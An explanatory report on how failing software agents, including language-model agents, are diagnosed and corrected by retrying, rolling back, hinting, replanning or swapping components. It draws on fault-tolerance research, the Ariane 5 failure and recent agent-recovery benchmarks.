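# Repairing a failing software agent or replacing its components with diverse alternatives

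## Two ways to correct a failing agent: change its behaviour or change its components

A software agent is a program that takes in information about some part of the world, decides what to do and does it, usually repeatedly and without a person approving each step. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills reads the supplier, amount and date on each incoming invoice, compares them with the company's orders and schedules the payments. Each of its components has its own job, such as reading dates, adding up sums or sending instructions to the bank. In many recent agents, a language model plans between these steps and calls the other components as tools.

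Whoever is responsible for a failing agent can correct it in two ways. They can correct what the agent does without changing its software, by having it redo a step or by fixing an entry. Or they can change the software, typically by replacing the failed component with another that does the same job. Replacing a component takes more work, and it only helps if the new component correctly handles the cases where the old one failed.

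### The object level and the meta-level

The names for these two places come from research on metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, drew three boxes in a row. On the left is the ground level, the world in which the agent acts. In the middle is the object level, where the agent reasons about that world. Perception runs from the ground level to the object level, and the choice of an action runs back. On the right is the meta-level, which is connected to the object level in the same way, with monitoring running from the object level to the meta-level and control running back.

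*Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) specifies the components of an agent with a single meta-level, and describes this design as a specific instance of Cox and Raja's scheme. Each level has sensors, knowledge and effectors (the parts that carry out a change), but the levels differ in what they monitor and act on.

| | Senses | Knows | Can change |
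|---|---|---|---|
| Object level | The outside world | How the world is, and what it will probably do next | The outside world |
| Meta-level | A log or trace of the object level's activity | Which components exist, what state they are in, how they normally behave | Object-level components, their settings, and what the agent sets out to learn |

The object level in Kennedy's design also has a fast path from sensors straight to effectors, for reactions that need no reasoning. The meta-level builds its model of normal behaviour during a period in which the agent observes its own processing.

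Her example of the difference is a robot with toy blocks. The robot's object level predicts that moving the red block onto the blue block will cover the top of the blue one. Its meta-level does not rely on that knowledge and can evaluate it. It might predict that the robot's understanding of "blocks" and "surfaces" is too limited for the task and that the robot is likely to get confused.

Kennedy describes two signs of trouble that a meta-level can detect. Sometimes the agent's reasoning is unusual although the world looks normal, for instance when it dwells on irrelevant details. At other times the world does not match the agent's predictions, as when a robot expects to lift a tea cup easily but finds it stuck to the table. In the second case, the agent may simply lack knowledge, or a component such as the one that interprets sensor readings may have failed. The correction depends on the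 cause, since a robot that has never encountered a stuck cup needs to learn about them, while one with a broken sensor interpreter needs a working one.

### Sorting corrections by what they change

An object-level countermeasure, or repair, corrects the agent's behaviour in its application and leaves its components in place. A meta-level countermeasure, or replacement, changes which software component performs the task.

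Suppose a supervisor sees that an agent has got a sum wrong. Telling the agent to recheck the sum is repair, while swapping its calculator for another is replacement. The same supervisor could make either decision on the same evidence, so the distinction doesn't depend on who decides. The supervisor could be a person, a monitoring program or the agent's own meta-level, which in Kennedy's design can do either.

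A meta-level process can correct a failing agent by changing only its behaviour. In *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task*, Staley and Scheutz (2021) simulated two robots that kept a space station running by finding and fixing failed fuel tubes. They broke one robot's repair tool and gave the robot no direct way to sense the damage. After a few failed attempts to fix a tube, the robot's monitoring software inferred that the repair action no longer worked. The robot then gave up its repair role and went on scanning for damage on behalf of its partner. Although the decision came from meta-level software that monitors the robot's own performance, the correction counts as a repair because the robot changed its behaviour and kept the same components.

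Switching roles brought only a modest improvement. Over 17 trials, teams that switched roles fixed 9.35 tubes on average, against 7.58 for teams whose damaged robot kept working on a tube it could not fix. Two intact robots fixed 18 every time, but the experimenters stopped the trial at that point, so changing the behaviour made up at most a sixth of the shortfall. It also left the station with only one working repair tool.

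Some corrections are hard to classify. Patching a component's code counts as replacement, even if only one line changes, because different software does the work afterwards. Learning is harder to classify. An agent that stores a new fact about a supplier keeps the same components, but retraining its date reader from scratch effectively gives it a new one.

Authors use all of these terms differently. Cox and Raja use "meta-level" for any control of reasoning. Their standard case is a planner that always has a current best plan and can improve it by running longer. The meta-level weighs the expected gain from more planning against the loss from waiting, then either continues planning or acts. In this case, nothing has failed and no component changes. Telling an agent to recheck a sum would also be meta-level control in their sense.

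Kennedy uses "repair" for what this report calls replacement. In her implementation, the system "repaired" a faulty component by substituting a trusted backup. *Principles of multi-level reflection for fault tolerant architectures* (2002) assigns fault-tolerance mechanisms in general to a meta-level, separate from the application they protect. In *Object level and Meta level*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Langosco and plex (2023) use the terms even more loosely, to contrast a specific issue with general principles. For them, planning a project is object-level, and taking a course in project management is more meta.

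The closest match to the division between changing behaviour and changing components comes from software engineering. *Composing adaptive software* (McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2004) uses "compositional adaptation" to mean exchanging a program's components, even while the program runs, and distinguishes this from tuning its variables or selecting among its strategies. The paper is about adapting programs to changed surroundings rather than repairing failures, but it makes nearly the same distinction.

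### Faults, failures and spares

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If a program overwrites a wrong value before anything uses it, the error causes no failure. A fault can also lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

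Software faults are design faults in a broad sense. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) uses the term for any fault that people introduce while specifying, designing or implementing a system. This matters for spares, the components an operator keeps ready to take over from others.

The cheapest spare is an identical copy. Avižienis and colleagues explain when it works. Against physical faults, builders can use channels of the same design, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently: a worn-out chip in one unit leaves the chip in the other unit as it was. Identical copies can also cope with design faults that appear only under elusive, hard-to-reproduce conditions, because the system can go back to an earlier state and try again. They do not cope with a design fault that returns whenever its conditions return. Every copy contains it, and every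 copy that receives the same input fails in the same way. (Telling transient faults from persistent ones is a large part of diagnosis.)

For such faults, Avižienis and colleagues prescribe design diversity, meaning separate designs and implementations of the same function. The resulting programs are called versions, and an adjudicator selects which output to use. In recovery blocks, the adjudicator tests one version's result and tries another version if the result fails the test. In N-version programming, it selects a result by vote among several versions.

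Diverse versions of a component can still fail on the same input, even when they are built separately. This is called a coincident failure. Powell and colleagues list correlated faults among the primary causes of failure in N-version systems.

### Ariane 5: a spare with the same fault

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement and send the data to the main computer for steering. One was active, and the other ran alongside it on standby so that the main computer could switch over at once. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

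The fault was in code carried over from Ariane 4. This code aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown, and the developers kept it for commonality. One value the code calculated depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The code converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value stayed within that limit on Ariane 4 but exceeded it on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

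The developers' analysis had found seven variables at risk of this sort of overflow, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that overflowed, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small.

The standby unit failed first, 36.7 seconds into the sequence. The active unit, which was running the same code on the same flight, failed about 0.05 seconds later. (*Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's public summary of the inquiry, calls the two failures simultaneous.) The main computer therefore had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

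Both units were physically intact. They stopped because the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception, meaning any error condition the software detected. This rule is sensible if an exception means that hardware has failed at random and a working spare is available. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found a "bias towards the mitigation of random failure" throughout the development.

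A diverse standby might have saved the rocket, since a second team might have protected the conversion or chosen a wider number format. The evidence supports this only as a possibility.

The Board attributed the loss to errors in both specification and design. The specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown, and a second team would have worked from the same document. The Board's fourteen recommendations included stopping the alignment function at lift-off, having sensors continue to send their best available data, testing with real equipment and realistic inputs, and providing backup capabilities where technically feasible. The Board did not recommend developing a second version of the software.

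### An invoice agent that confuses day and month

The agent that pays bills can have the same trouble on a smaller scale. Suppose its date reader reads numeric dates as month first unless that gives an impossible date, in which case it reads them as day first. A supplier who writes the day first sends an invoice dated 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March. The date reader returns 3 April. Payment is due 30 days after the invoice date, on 3 April, but the agent schedules it for 3 May.

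The fault is the month-first rule, the error is the wrong date in the agent's records, and the failure is a payment that arrives a month late. With this supplier the fault is active on 132 dates a year. It is dormant on the rest, because 25/03 can only mean 25 March and 03/03 is the same date in either order. A tester who picked only invoices from late in the month would find nothing wrong.

Suppose a clerk spots the entry in time and tells the agent to recheck it. The agent compares the invoice with the delivery note, sees that the goods arrived on 2 March, and corrects the date to 4 March. This correction is a repair. A standing instruction to compare every date from this supplier with the delivery note would also be a repair, because it would only catch the errors while the same reader kept misreading dates.

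A second copy of the same reader doesn't help here, because it also returns 3 April. If the agent takes agreement between two readers as a check, the wrong date now looks confirmed. The copy would help only if the machine running the original broke down.

Diverse replacement means installing a reader that another team built differently, perhaps one that looks up the supplier's country to determine the order of day and month. This reader returns 4 March. It has its own weaknesses, though, and both designs may fail on an invoice from a supplier with no country on record.

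How useful the new reader is as a spare depends on how often it fails on the same invoices as the old one. If each reader misreads one invoice in a hundred, two identical copies fail together on one in a hundred. If the readers' failures are independent, meaning that one reader's failure on a randomly chosen invoice doesn't change the other's chance of failing, they fail together on one in ten thousand. Two separately built readers that both tend to misread the same ambiguous dates will fail together at a rate between these two.

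## Finding what failed and whether it will fail again

A clerk who finds a wrong date in the invoice agent's records needs a diagnosis before deciding whether to have the invoice read again or to install a different date reader. Diagnosis has four steps: noticing the failure, locating the component that caused it, judging whether the fault is transient or persistent, and checking what it has already damaged. A transient fault may be gone on the next attempt, while a persistent one recurs whenever the same conditions do.

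Some systems attempt all of this automatically. Keromytis's *Characterizing Self-Healing Software Systems* describes a loop in which software monitors a program, diagnoses a fault, generates possible fixes and tests them before installing one. For a fix to be useful, the diagnosis has to identify the type of fault, the input or events that triggered it, and roughly where in the code it appeared.

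### Noticing the failure

An acceptance test checks at run time whether a component's output is good enough to use. An invariant is a condition that should always hold, such as a ledger's entries adding up to its balance. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) recommends building programs out of "fail-fast" processes, which check their inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures and stop as soon as they find an error. This keeps the error from spreading, but the checks only catch violations of conditions the programmer thought to check.

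The invoice agent's date reader swaps day and month on 132 dates a year for a supplier who writes the day first. For 66 of these, the wrong date is at least 27 days later than the right one, as when 4 March becomes 3 April. A test that rejects future dates catches all of them if invoices arrive within three weeks of their date. For the other 66, the wrong date is earlier, so an invoice from 3 April looks like one from 4 March that arrived late, and the agent pays it weeks too soon. A second test could reject invoices that appear more than three weeks old, but it would also reject correctly read invoices that arrive late.

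Another kind of detector runs two or more components on the same input and compares their outputs. Nobody has to specify the right answer, but the comparison misses every case in which the components return the same wrong answer, as two copies of the date reader would. A disagreement also doesn't show which component is wrong, and both may be right if they format the same answer differently. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, converts answers to a common format before scoring them because a bare name and the same name inside a database record are both correct.

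A monitoring program can also learn an agent's normal activity from its logs and raise an alarm when that activity changes. Staley and Scheutz describe work by Golombek and colleagues, who grouped the timing patterns of messages between a system's components to learn a model of normal and faulty operation. Such monitoring can reveal failures nobody foresaw, if there is enough past data and the failure changes the pattern. The date reader goes through the same steps whether its answer is right or wrong, so a model of those steps would miss all 132 errors.

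The choice of what to log also affects which faults can be detected. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the tools of language-model agents. They found that the agents made about as many tool calls as before, but the faults changed which tool the agents called next. Recording the order of calls might therefore have revealed faults that a count of calls would probably have missed.

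Finally, a monitor can measure how well the agent performs in its application. In Staley and Scheutz's simulation, for example, a space-station robot had a broken repair tool. Its software compared the result of each repair with the expected result, a tube in perfect condition. The comparison showed that the repairs were failing but did not identify the cause.

A performance monitor needs prompt feedback and usually several failures. For the invoice agent, the feedback might be a supplier's complaint about a late payment, weeks after the error. A supplier paid early has little reason to complain. Good results can also hide a failure. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent converted units from memory without calling its conversion tool. The language model that scored the runs gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools.

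### Locating the component

A failure often becomes visible in a different component from the one that caused it. If a payment goes out late, the scheduler may have correctly added 30 days to a wrong date. With a log of each component's inputs and outputs, an investigator can work backwards to the component that received a correct input and returned a wrong output. A more direct test is to give the suspected component an input with a known answer.

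In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Claude language model work through chains of arithmetic steps, each using the previous result, and introduced one error near the start to measure how far it spread. For faults other than tool errors, the average number of later steps with wrong results rose from 0.93 in chains of three steps to 4.67 in chains of seven. Much of this increase follows from the design, since each step depends on the last, but many real agents also pass results from one step to the next.

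When an agent calls tools, the investigator also has to determine whether the agent or the tool is at fault. Wang and colleagues call the agent's errors internal and the tool's errors external. An agent that passes the wrong arguments to a working tool has made an internal error, which correcting the arguments solves. If the tool is unavailable, the error is external and changing the arguments won't help.

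### Gray's argument for trying again

The simplest way to test whether a fault is transient is to retry the operation. Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant systems, argued that in mature software a retry usually fixes the failure too. According to Gray, design reviews, quality assurance, test releases and months or years of use remove most of the faults in industrial software that cause a failure every time, because these are easy to reproduce and find. The remaining faults depend on rare conditions, such as a device error, a full disk or two processes acting in an unlucky order. If the program returns to a clean state and repeats the operation, those conditions will probably have changed.

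Gray called the persistent faults "Bohrbugs", after the solid Bohr atom, and the elusive ones "Heisenbugs", after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. To estimate how common each kind was, he examined the error logs of the spooler (the program that queues print jobs) on several dozen Tandem systems. When one of the spooler's processes detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. The retry failed in only one of 132 cases.

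This count supports retrying, but it covers only one type of program from one company, and only faults that a process detected. A spooler that printed the wrong page but passed all its own checks would have left no entry in the log.

The argument doesn't apply to a misread specification either. Testing removes persistent faults only if the testers recognise the output as wrong. Suppose the developers of the date reader believed that all suppliers write the month first. Their tests would expect 3 April for 04/03/2026, and the reader would pass. Retrying would give 3 April again, because the error doesn't depend on timing, memory or any other temporary condition. Some faults of the kinds Gray lists can also persist. He includes counter overflow, but the similar overflow that destroyed Ariane 5 was caused by the rocket's actual velocity, which a retry would not have reduced.

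Other counts find far more persistent faults. Iannillo and colleagues classified failure reports from 1,774 public repositories of agent tools and found that 91% of those with a clear pattern described persistent faults. They compare this with a study of 18 space missions, in which 61% of 520 software faults were Bohrbugs. These results differ from Gray's partly because the studies counted different things. Gray counted failures in the daily operation of mature system software, whereas people tend to report faults that they can reproduce, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge. An operator therefore can't apply a general figure from either source to a new component.

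One successful retry doesn't show that a fault is gone, because some faults are intermittent. A component that fails half the time on a particular input will pass a single retry half the time.

### How language-model agents respond to failures

Many agents let the language model decide whether to retry. Iannillo and colleagues tested how well this works by using a program to corrupt, delay or block the responses that agents received from their tools. The agents used two of OpenAI's openly downloadable models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three software frameworks. Each combination of model and framework attempted 25 tasks three times with faults and six times without. The researchers based the mix of faults on the repository reports, so most were persistent. Faults reduced the average score for completing a task from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, and the larger model's score fell by at least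 as large a proportion as the smaller one's.

The agents did little diagnosis in their written reasoning. In the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the model typically mistook an external error for an internal one, guessing that it had used the wrong parameters or format. It then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. The model did not distinguish persistent faults from transient ones in any of these traces. On a car-pricing task, after all three tools had rejected its calls, an agent noted that it might be unable to get the data but kept trying until it ran out of turns.

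In Iannillo and colleagues' study, after 1,302 calls that hit a fault, agents switched to another tool 57% of the time, stopped calling tools 22% of the time and retried the same tool 21% of the time. Most of the switching came from one framework, which makes a new plan after every round. Only 38 of the 450 runs with faults included three or more consecutive calls to the same failing tool. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that agents universally treat failures as transient, but these results support only a weaker claim.

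Switching tools is often a sensible response to a persistent fault, but it couldn't help much here because a persistent fault, once active, affected every later call to any tool. The low scores therefore reflect the loss of all tools as well as poor diagnosis. The experiment also can't show whether agents treat transient faults differently, because only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

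Chen and colleagues studied faults that may produce no error message. They altered the prompts in their arithmetic chain to simulate five kinds of fault, with 30 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each.

| Simulated fault | Correct final results, arithmetic | Correct final results, same sums as a loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Misleading information in the context | 0% | 0% |
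| Conflicting outputs from other agents | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed in the arithmetic version, the model did the sum itself. In the last three cases, which Chen and colleagues call latent failures, retrying reproduced the error and delayed its detection. Two other Claude models showed nearly the same pattern. The zeros are less surprising than they look, because the fault was still present during the retries and any uncorrected error spoiled the rest of the chain. Still, the model rarely noticed these faults without help, even when it had another attempt.

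*Hell or High Water* tests how agents perform after receiving a clear diagnosis. Wang and colleagues wrote 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them, with at least two separate ways to answer each question. They then disabled a function that the agent tried to use, and used the error message to tell the agent that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three open-weight models lost 39% to 45% of their original accuracy.

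For every model, over half of the failures occurred because the agent's searches never found the right function. When the experimenters supplied only the three functions relevant to a question, disabling one reduced the Qwen 2.5 model's performance only slightly. At least for that model, finding an alternative among thousands of functions seems to have been harder than understanding the message.

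Agents also differed in whether they recognised an impossible task. When they had only unsuitable functions, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly often before running out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. These models are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

None of the three experiments directly measures how well agents distinguish transient from persistent faults. Measuring that would require many faults of both kinds. Still, the results are a reason to record failed calls outside the model, where a supervisor can see when the same call has failed repeatedly.

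### Checking what the fault has damaged

A component may work again after a restart and still leave wrong data behind. Recovery systems often save a program's state at intervals to return to after a failure. If the fault has already corrupted that state, the system restores the corruption. Chandra and Chen (2002), in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, measured how often this happens in real applications. They found that general-purpose recovery worked well for faults in the operating system but poorly for faults in the application, because the saved state often included the corruption.

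Invariants can help find damaged data. Keromytis describes a technique by Demsky and Rinard that checks data structures against constraints written in advance and changes any structures that violate them. The changed data satisfies the constraints but may still be incorrect. For example, the technique could replace an invoice date in the future with an earlier date that is also wrong.

A trusted copy of the original data is more useful. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool errors when it had permission to correct errors and also received the correct value from the step before the fault, compared with 8% when it had permission alone. The equivalent for the invoice agent is to keep every original invoice file so that the clerk can check the stored dates against them.

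### Diagnosing the invoice agent

Suppose the clerk finds 3 April in the records for an invoice from 4 March. The file may have been garbled on its way to the agent, which is probably a transient fault, or the date reader may be faulty. These observations help to separate the two:

| Observation | Garbled file | Faulty date reader |
|---|---|---|
| The text that reached the reader | Differs from the supplier's copy | Correctly shows 04/03/2026 |
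| Other fields on the invoice | May also contain errors | Correct |
| A fresh copy of the file, read by the same reader | Probably gives 4 March | Gives 3 April again |
| A clean test invoice from this supplier, dated 05/06/2026 | Gives 5 June | Gives 6 May |
| Other invoices from this supplier | Errors on any date | Errors only when the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month |

The clerk should fetch a fresh copy rather than have the agent reread the stored one. A damaged file gives the same wrong result each time, so rereading it would make a transient fault in the transfer look like a persistent fault in the reader. The clerk should also keep the damaged copy, since it is the best evidence of what went wrong.

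If the evidence points to the reader, it has probably misread other invoices too. The clerk needs to go back to the day the reader went into use, list every invoice with an ambiguous date from suppliers who write the day first, and compare the stored dates with the originals. The agent can still reschedule pending payments. Among the payments already made, the clerk has to look for early ones as well as late ones, because suppliers will probably have complained only about the late ones.

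## Repairing behaviour with the same components

Once the clerk knows what went wrong, the lightest repair is to have the same software try again. Heavier repairs give it a clean state to restart from, a hint, a new plan or a lesson from an earlier failure. The heaviest repair changes the component's code. Heavier repairs generally require more knowledge of the failure and can do harm if that knowledge is wrong.

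### Plain retry

A plain retry repeats a step with the same input. In ordinary software, only circumstances such as timing or machine load differ between attempts, so a retry helps with transient faults. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a retry may also fix a model's error even when the circumstances haven't changed.

How often retrying without feedback succeeds depends on the task. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran failed customer-service tasks up to three times without feedback. With Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-max, these retries succeeded on 23 of 26 failed retail tasks but only 22 of 83 failed banking tasks, which involve longer procedures and stricter rules. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they succeeded on about 17% of the failed banking tasks.

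A retried step must be safe to repeat. If a bank has made a payment but its confirmation got lost, repeating the instruction pays the supplier twice, unless each payment has a unique number that lets the bank reject the duplicate. The operator also needs some way to recognise success. Otherwise, if a retry gives a different answer, the operator has no reason to prefer either one.

### Rollback and rerun

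A rollback restores an earlier state and reruns the steps after it. This removes wrong intermediate results that retrying the last step would keep. For example, if the invoice agent's scheduler received a wrong date, retrying the scheduler would add 30 days to the same wrong date.

The saved state, or checkpoint, must predate any damage from the fault, but Chandra and Chen's results show that it often doesn't. For an agent built on a language model, the state includes the conversation so far, since the model reads it before choosing each step. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, rebuilt this conversation from logs up to the last step in which the agent had gathered facts. The model then regenerated every later step.

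Programs can also roll back a single function. In *The Case for Self-Healing Software*, Keromytis proposes saving the program's state when a function known to be faulty starts. If the function fails, the program restores that state and continues as though the function had returned an error. He expects most programs to handle such errors gracefully, but notes that the approach does not guarantee a correct final result.

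Rollback can't undo effects outside the system. An agent rolled back to a state before it sent a payment has no memory of the payment and may send it again. Benchmarks can hide this problem because a researcher can reset a simulated bank between attempts.

### A hint that names the failed check

A rollback gives the model another chance but no new information. Dubey tested how much a hint adds. The agents used tools to gather figures and then had to state a total. One program recalculated the total from the tool results the agent had received, and another checked whether the agent had made every required tool call. These checks flagged 55 of 120 runs, and all 55 were wrong. Dubey returned each flagged run to the same checkpoint and reran it three times under each of several conditions.

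| Added to the rerun | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to recheck | 36% |
| The check's finding, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them.

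It was also the only hint that clearly beat a plain rerun after Dubey corrected for testing several hints at once. However, Dubey didn't compare the hints with each other, so the gap between 45% and 36% may be due to chance. More surprisingly, the hints that supplied values recovered no more runs than a general instruction to recheck, even though they contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

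A separate program with access to the true answers graded the reruns, and the repair prompt never included its grades. The checks used only information that a deployed system would have. But someone has to specify in advance which calls a task requires and how to calculate its total, which is easier for an expense report than for an open-ended request. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures from one batch of runs, but on 120 later runs the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms.

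The check also passes a total that is correct for the wrong inputs, so it misses a tool that returns a plausible but wrong number. A hint can't fix a broken tool either. In a smaller trial with 25 live runs and five types of fault, rerunning only helped agents that had drifted from their goal, fixing four of those five runs. Where the tools were broken, a rerun fetched the same broken result. The most useful response was to stop early, which halted agents caught in a loop after 10 steps instead of 30.

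### Replanning from a diagnosis

Replanning changes which steps the agent takes or their order. For example, the space-station robot gave up its repair role and went on scanning for damage. To replan well, the agent needs to know which decision caused the failure, and that decision may have come long before the failure became visible. In 78 banking failures that involved a wrong or missing action, Zhao and colleagues found that the first such error came a median of four required steps before the end. In three quarters of these failures, the agent violated more than one requirement, so an investigator also has to separate the original error from its consequences.

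The AgentTether system diagnoses an agent's failed run and guides the next attempt. It divides the log into units, each containing one decision and its result, and links units that share data or an error. One detector flags units that differ from the pattern it learned from 21,143 successful runs on other kinds of task. Another flags units that stand out within the failed run. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses this evidence to identify the cause and suggest how to recover, and AgentTether turns its diagnosis into instructions for the next attempt. AgentTether also records which problems earlier attempts fixed. During the rerun, it can add reminders when the agent repeats itself, strays from the instructions or omits an expected action.

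Zhao and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks on its first attempt, including 83 of 97 banking tasks. Each repair method then had up to three attempts at the failed tasks.

| Method | Banking tasks repaired | All tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 26.5% | 43.1% |
| Feedback on the outcome only | 20.5% | 39.0% |
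| Reflexion: the agent reflects on its own failure | 26.5% | 44.7% |
| AgentTether, instructions only | 47.0% | 60.2% |
| AgentTether, instructions and reminders | 59.0% | 69.1% |

With GPT-5.4, AgentTether repaired 56 of 86 failed banking tasks (65%). Instructions alone repaired 60%, so most of the gain over blind retry came from the diagnosis.

The reminders are needed because agents often stop following instructions. Zhao and colleagues examined 173 reruns in which the agent received instructions only at the start. Nearly all of the agents followed them at first, but 29% had violated at least one by the fifth tool call, and half had done so by about the thirteenth. Adding reminders fixed 13 banking tasks that instructions alone had not, but three tasks that instructions alone had fixed failed when reminders were added. Agents received an average of 29 reminders in those three tasks, compared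 with 11 in the 13 that reminders fixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings about a necessary action can make an agent keep replanning instead of carrying it out.

The 59% and 65% probably overstate what a company could expect from the same system. Zhao and colleagues describe AgentTether as needing no correct answers, but it attempted repairs only on runs that the benchmark had marked as failed, and it stopped once an attempt had solved the task. The model that diagnosed the failures also received evidence about the outcome. A deployed system would have to detect failures itself, and it might try to repair some runs that had succeeded. Some of the information behind the reminders may also have come from the benchmark's answers, since the reminders depend on a list of expected actions and deliberately withhold the exact expected values from the agent.

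Blind retry was also given information about which tasks had failed and when to stop, so the comparison between the methods is a fairer guide than the absolute figures. The comparison suggests that a good diagnosis helps considerably with long tasks, at least if the operator already knows that the run has failed.

### Storing a recovery lesson

An agent can also make a repair last beyond the current task by storing what it learned from the failure. But it may later apply the lesson where it doesn't fit. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent with a set of recovery rules permanently in its prompt. The agent found a product that matched the request, but the rules kept it comparing alternatives and it never bought anything.

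Sentry therefore keeps lessons out of the prompt until it detects a matching failure. It monitors the agent's last five steps. If the agent proposes an action that the environment can't execute, Sentry prompts it for a valid one. If the agent is stuck, or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry retrieves up to five lessons from similar failures and uses them to write guidance. It then examines the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if it judges that the agent has recovered.

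Ji and colleagues compared Sentry with four other systems that monitor agents and intervene. The agents and all of Sentry's components used the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | Best other monitor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping), average reward | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps), tests passed | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs), issues resolved | 20% | 24% | 30% |
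| Mind2Web Replay (recorded web tasks), steps completed | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

Lessons account for only part of this gain. On 50 new WebShop tasks, Sentry scored 0.251 with no stored lessons and 0.364 with a fixed set learned from 50 other tasks. When the same lessons were also always visible to the agent, the score fell to 0.296. Removing the check on whether the agent needed help did even more harm, reducing the score in the main WebShop test to 0.136, below that of the agent alone.

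To isolate the effect of the guidance, Ji and colleagues copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to intervene, then let one copy continue with guidance and the other without it. Sentry itself rated 60.5% of the guided copies as having recovered from the immediate problem, compared with 33.5% of the unguided copies. The benefit was smaller in the benchmarks' final scores. The guided copy scored higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101, so many recoveries evidently did not change the final result.

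Sentry had no access to the benchmarks' scores, so in that respect it could work the same way in deployment. Its verification is fallible, though. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of its judgements about recovery in a sample of 99, so some "verified" lessons probably come from failed repairs. Verification still seems useful, since removing it lowered the WebShop score from 0.468 to 0.343.

Only Mind2Web Replay uses the correct answers to give agents feedback. It compares each action with an annotated correct action, rejects any that doesn't match and lets the agent try again from the same page. A live website would carry out the wrong click, so the scores don't measure how well the agents would recover on one. The comparison between methods is still fair because all of them received this feedback.

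### Patching the component

A patch to a component's code counts as a replacement, but it is a borderline case. Some patches leave nearly all of the code unchanged and act only when a particular error occurs, which makes them similar to repairs.

ClearView is an early system that wrote such patches automatically. At the time, the usual response to a detected attack was to shut the program down. Ernst (2009), in *Self-defending software*, points out that this loses data and does nothing to stop the attack from recurring. Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software*, designed ClearView to keep the program running instead. It needs no source code and works in five steps:

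1. It observes normal use and records conditions that always hold, for example that the length of a certain piece of text is at least one.
2. It monitors the program for writes outside the permitted memory and jumps to unauthorised code, and stops the program when it detects one.
3. When the attack recurs, it looks for recorded conditions near the failure that hold in normal use but not during the attack.
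4. It generates patches that enforce such a condition, for example by changing a negative length to one.
5. It installs a patch in the running program and discards it if the program still fails or crashes.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, hired an outside company to attack copies of the Firefox browser that ClearView was protecting. This red team developed ten exploits, and ClearView blocked all of them. For seven, it also found a patch that let Firefox keep running through the attack and display later pages correctly. The red team couldn't find a legitimate page that the patched browser handled wrongly, or trigger a patch when there was no attack.

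Perkins and colleagues later got ClearView to patch two of the other three exploits. One required searching a larger part of the program for violated conditions, and the other required more examples of normal use. Patching the remaining exploit required a condition involving the sum of several lengths, which was too complex for ClearView to learn.

On average, ClearView produced a successful patch in 4.9 minutes, while developers took 28 days to write and distribute one. But ClearView usually had to encounter an attack at least four times, and one attack took twelve because it exploited three separate defects. The red team also waited for ClearView to finish responding before attacking again, which real attackers might not do. With all the monitors running, pages took three times as long to load.

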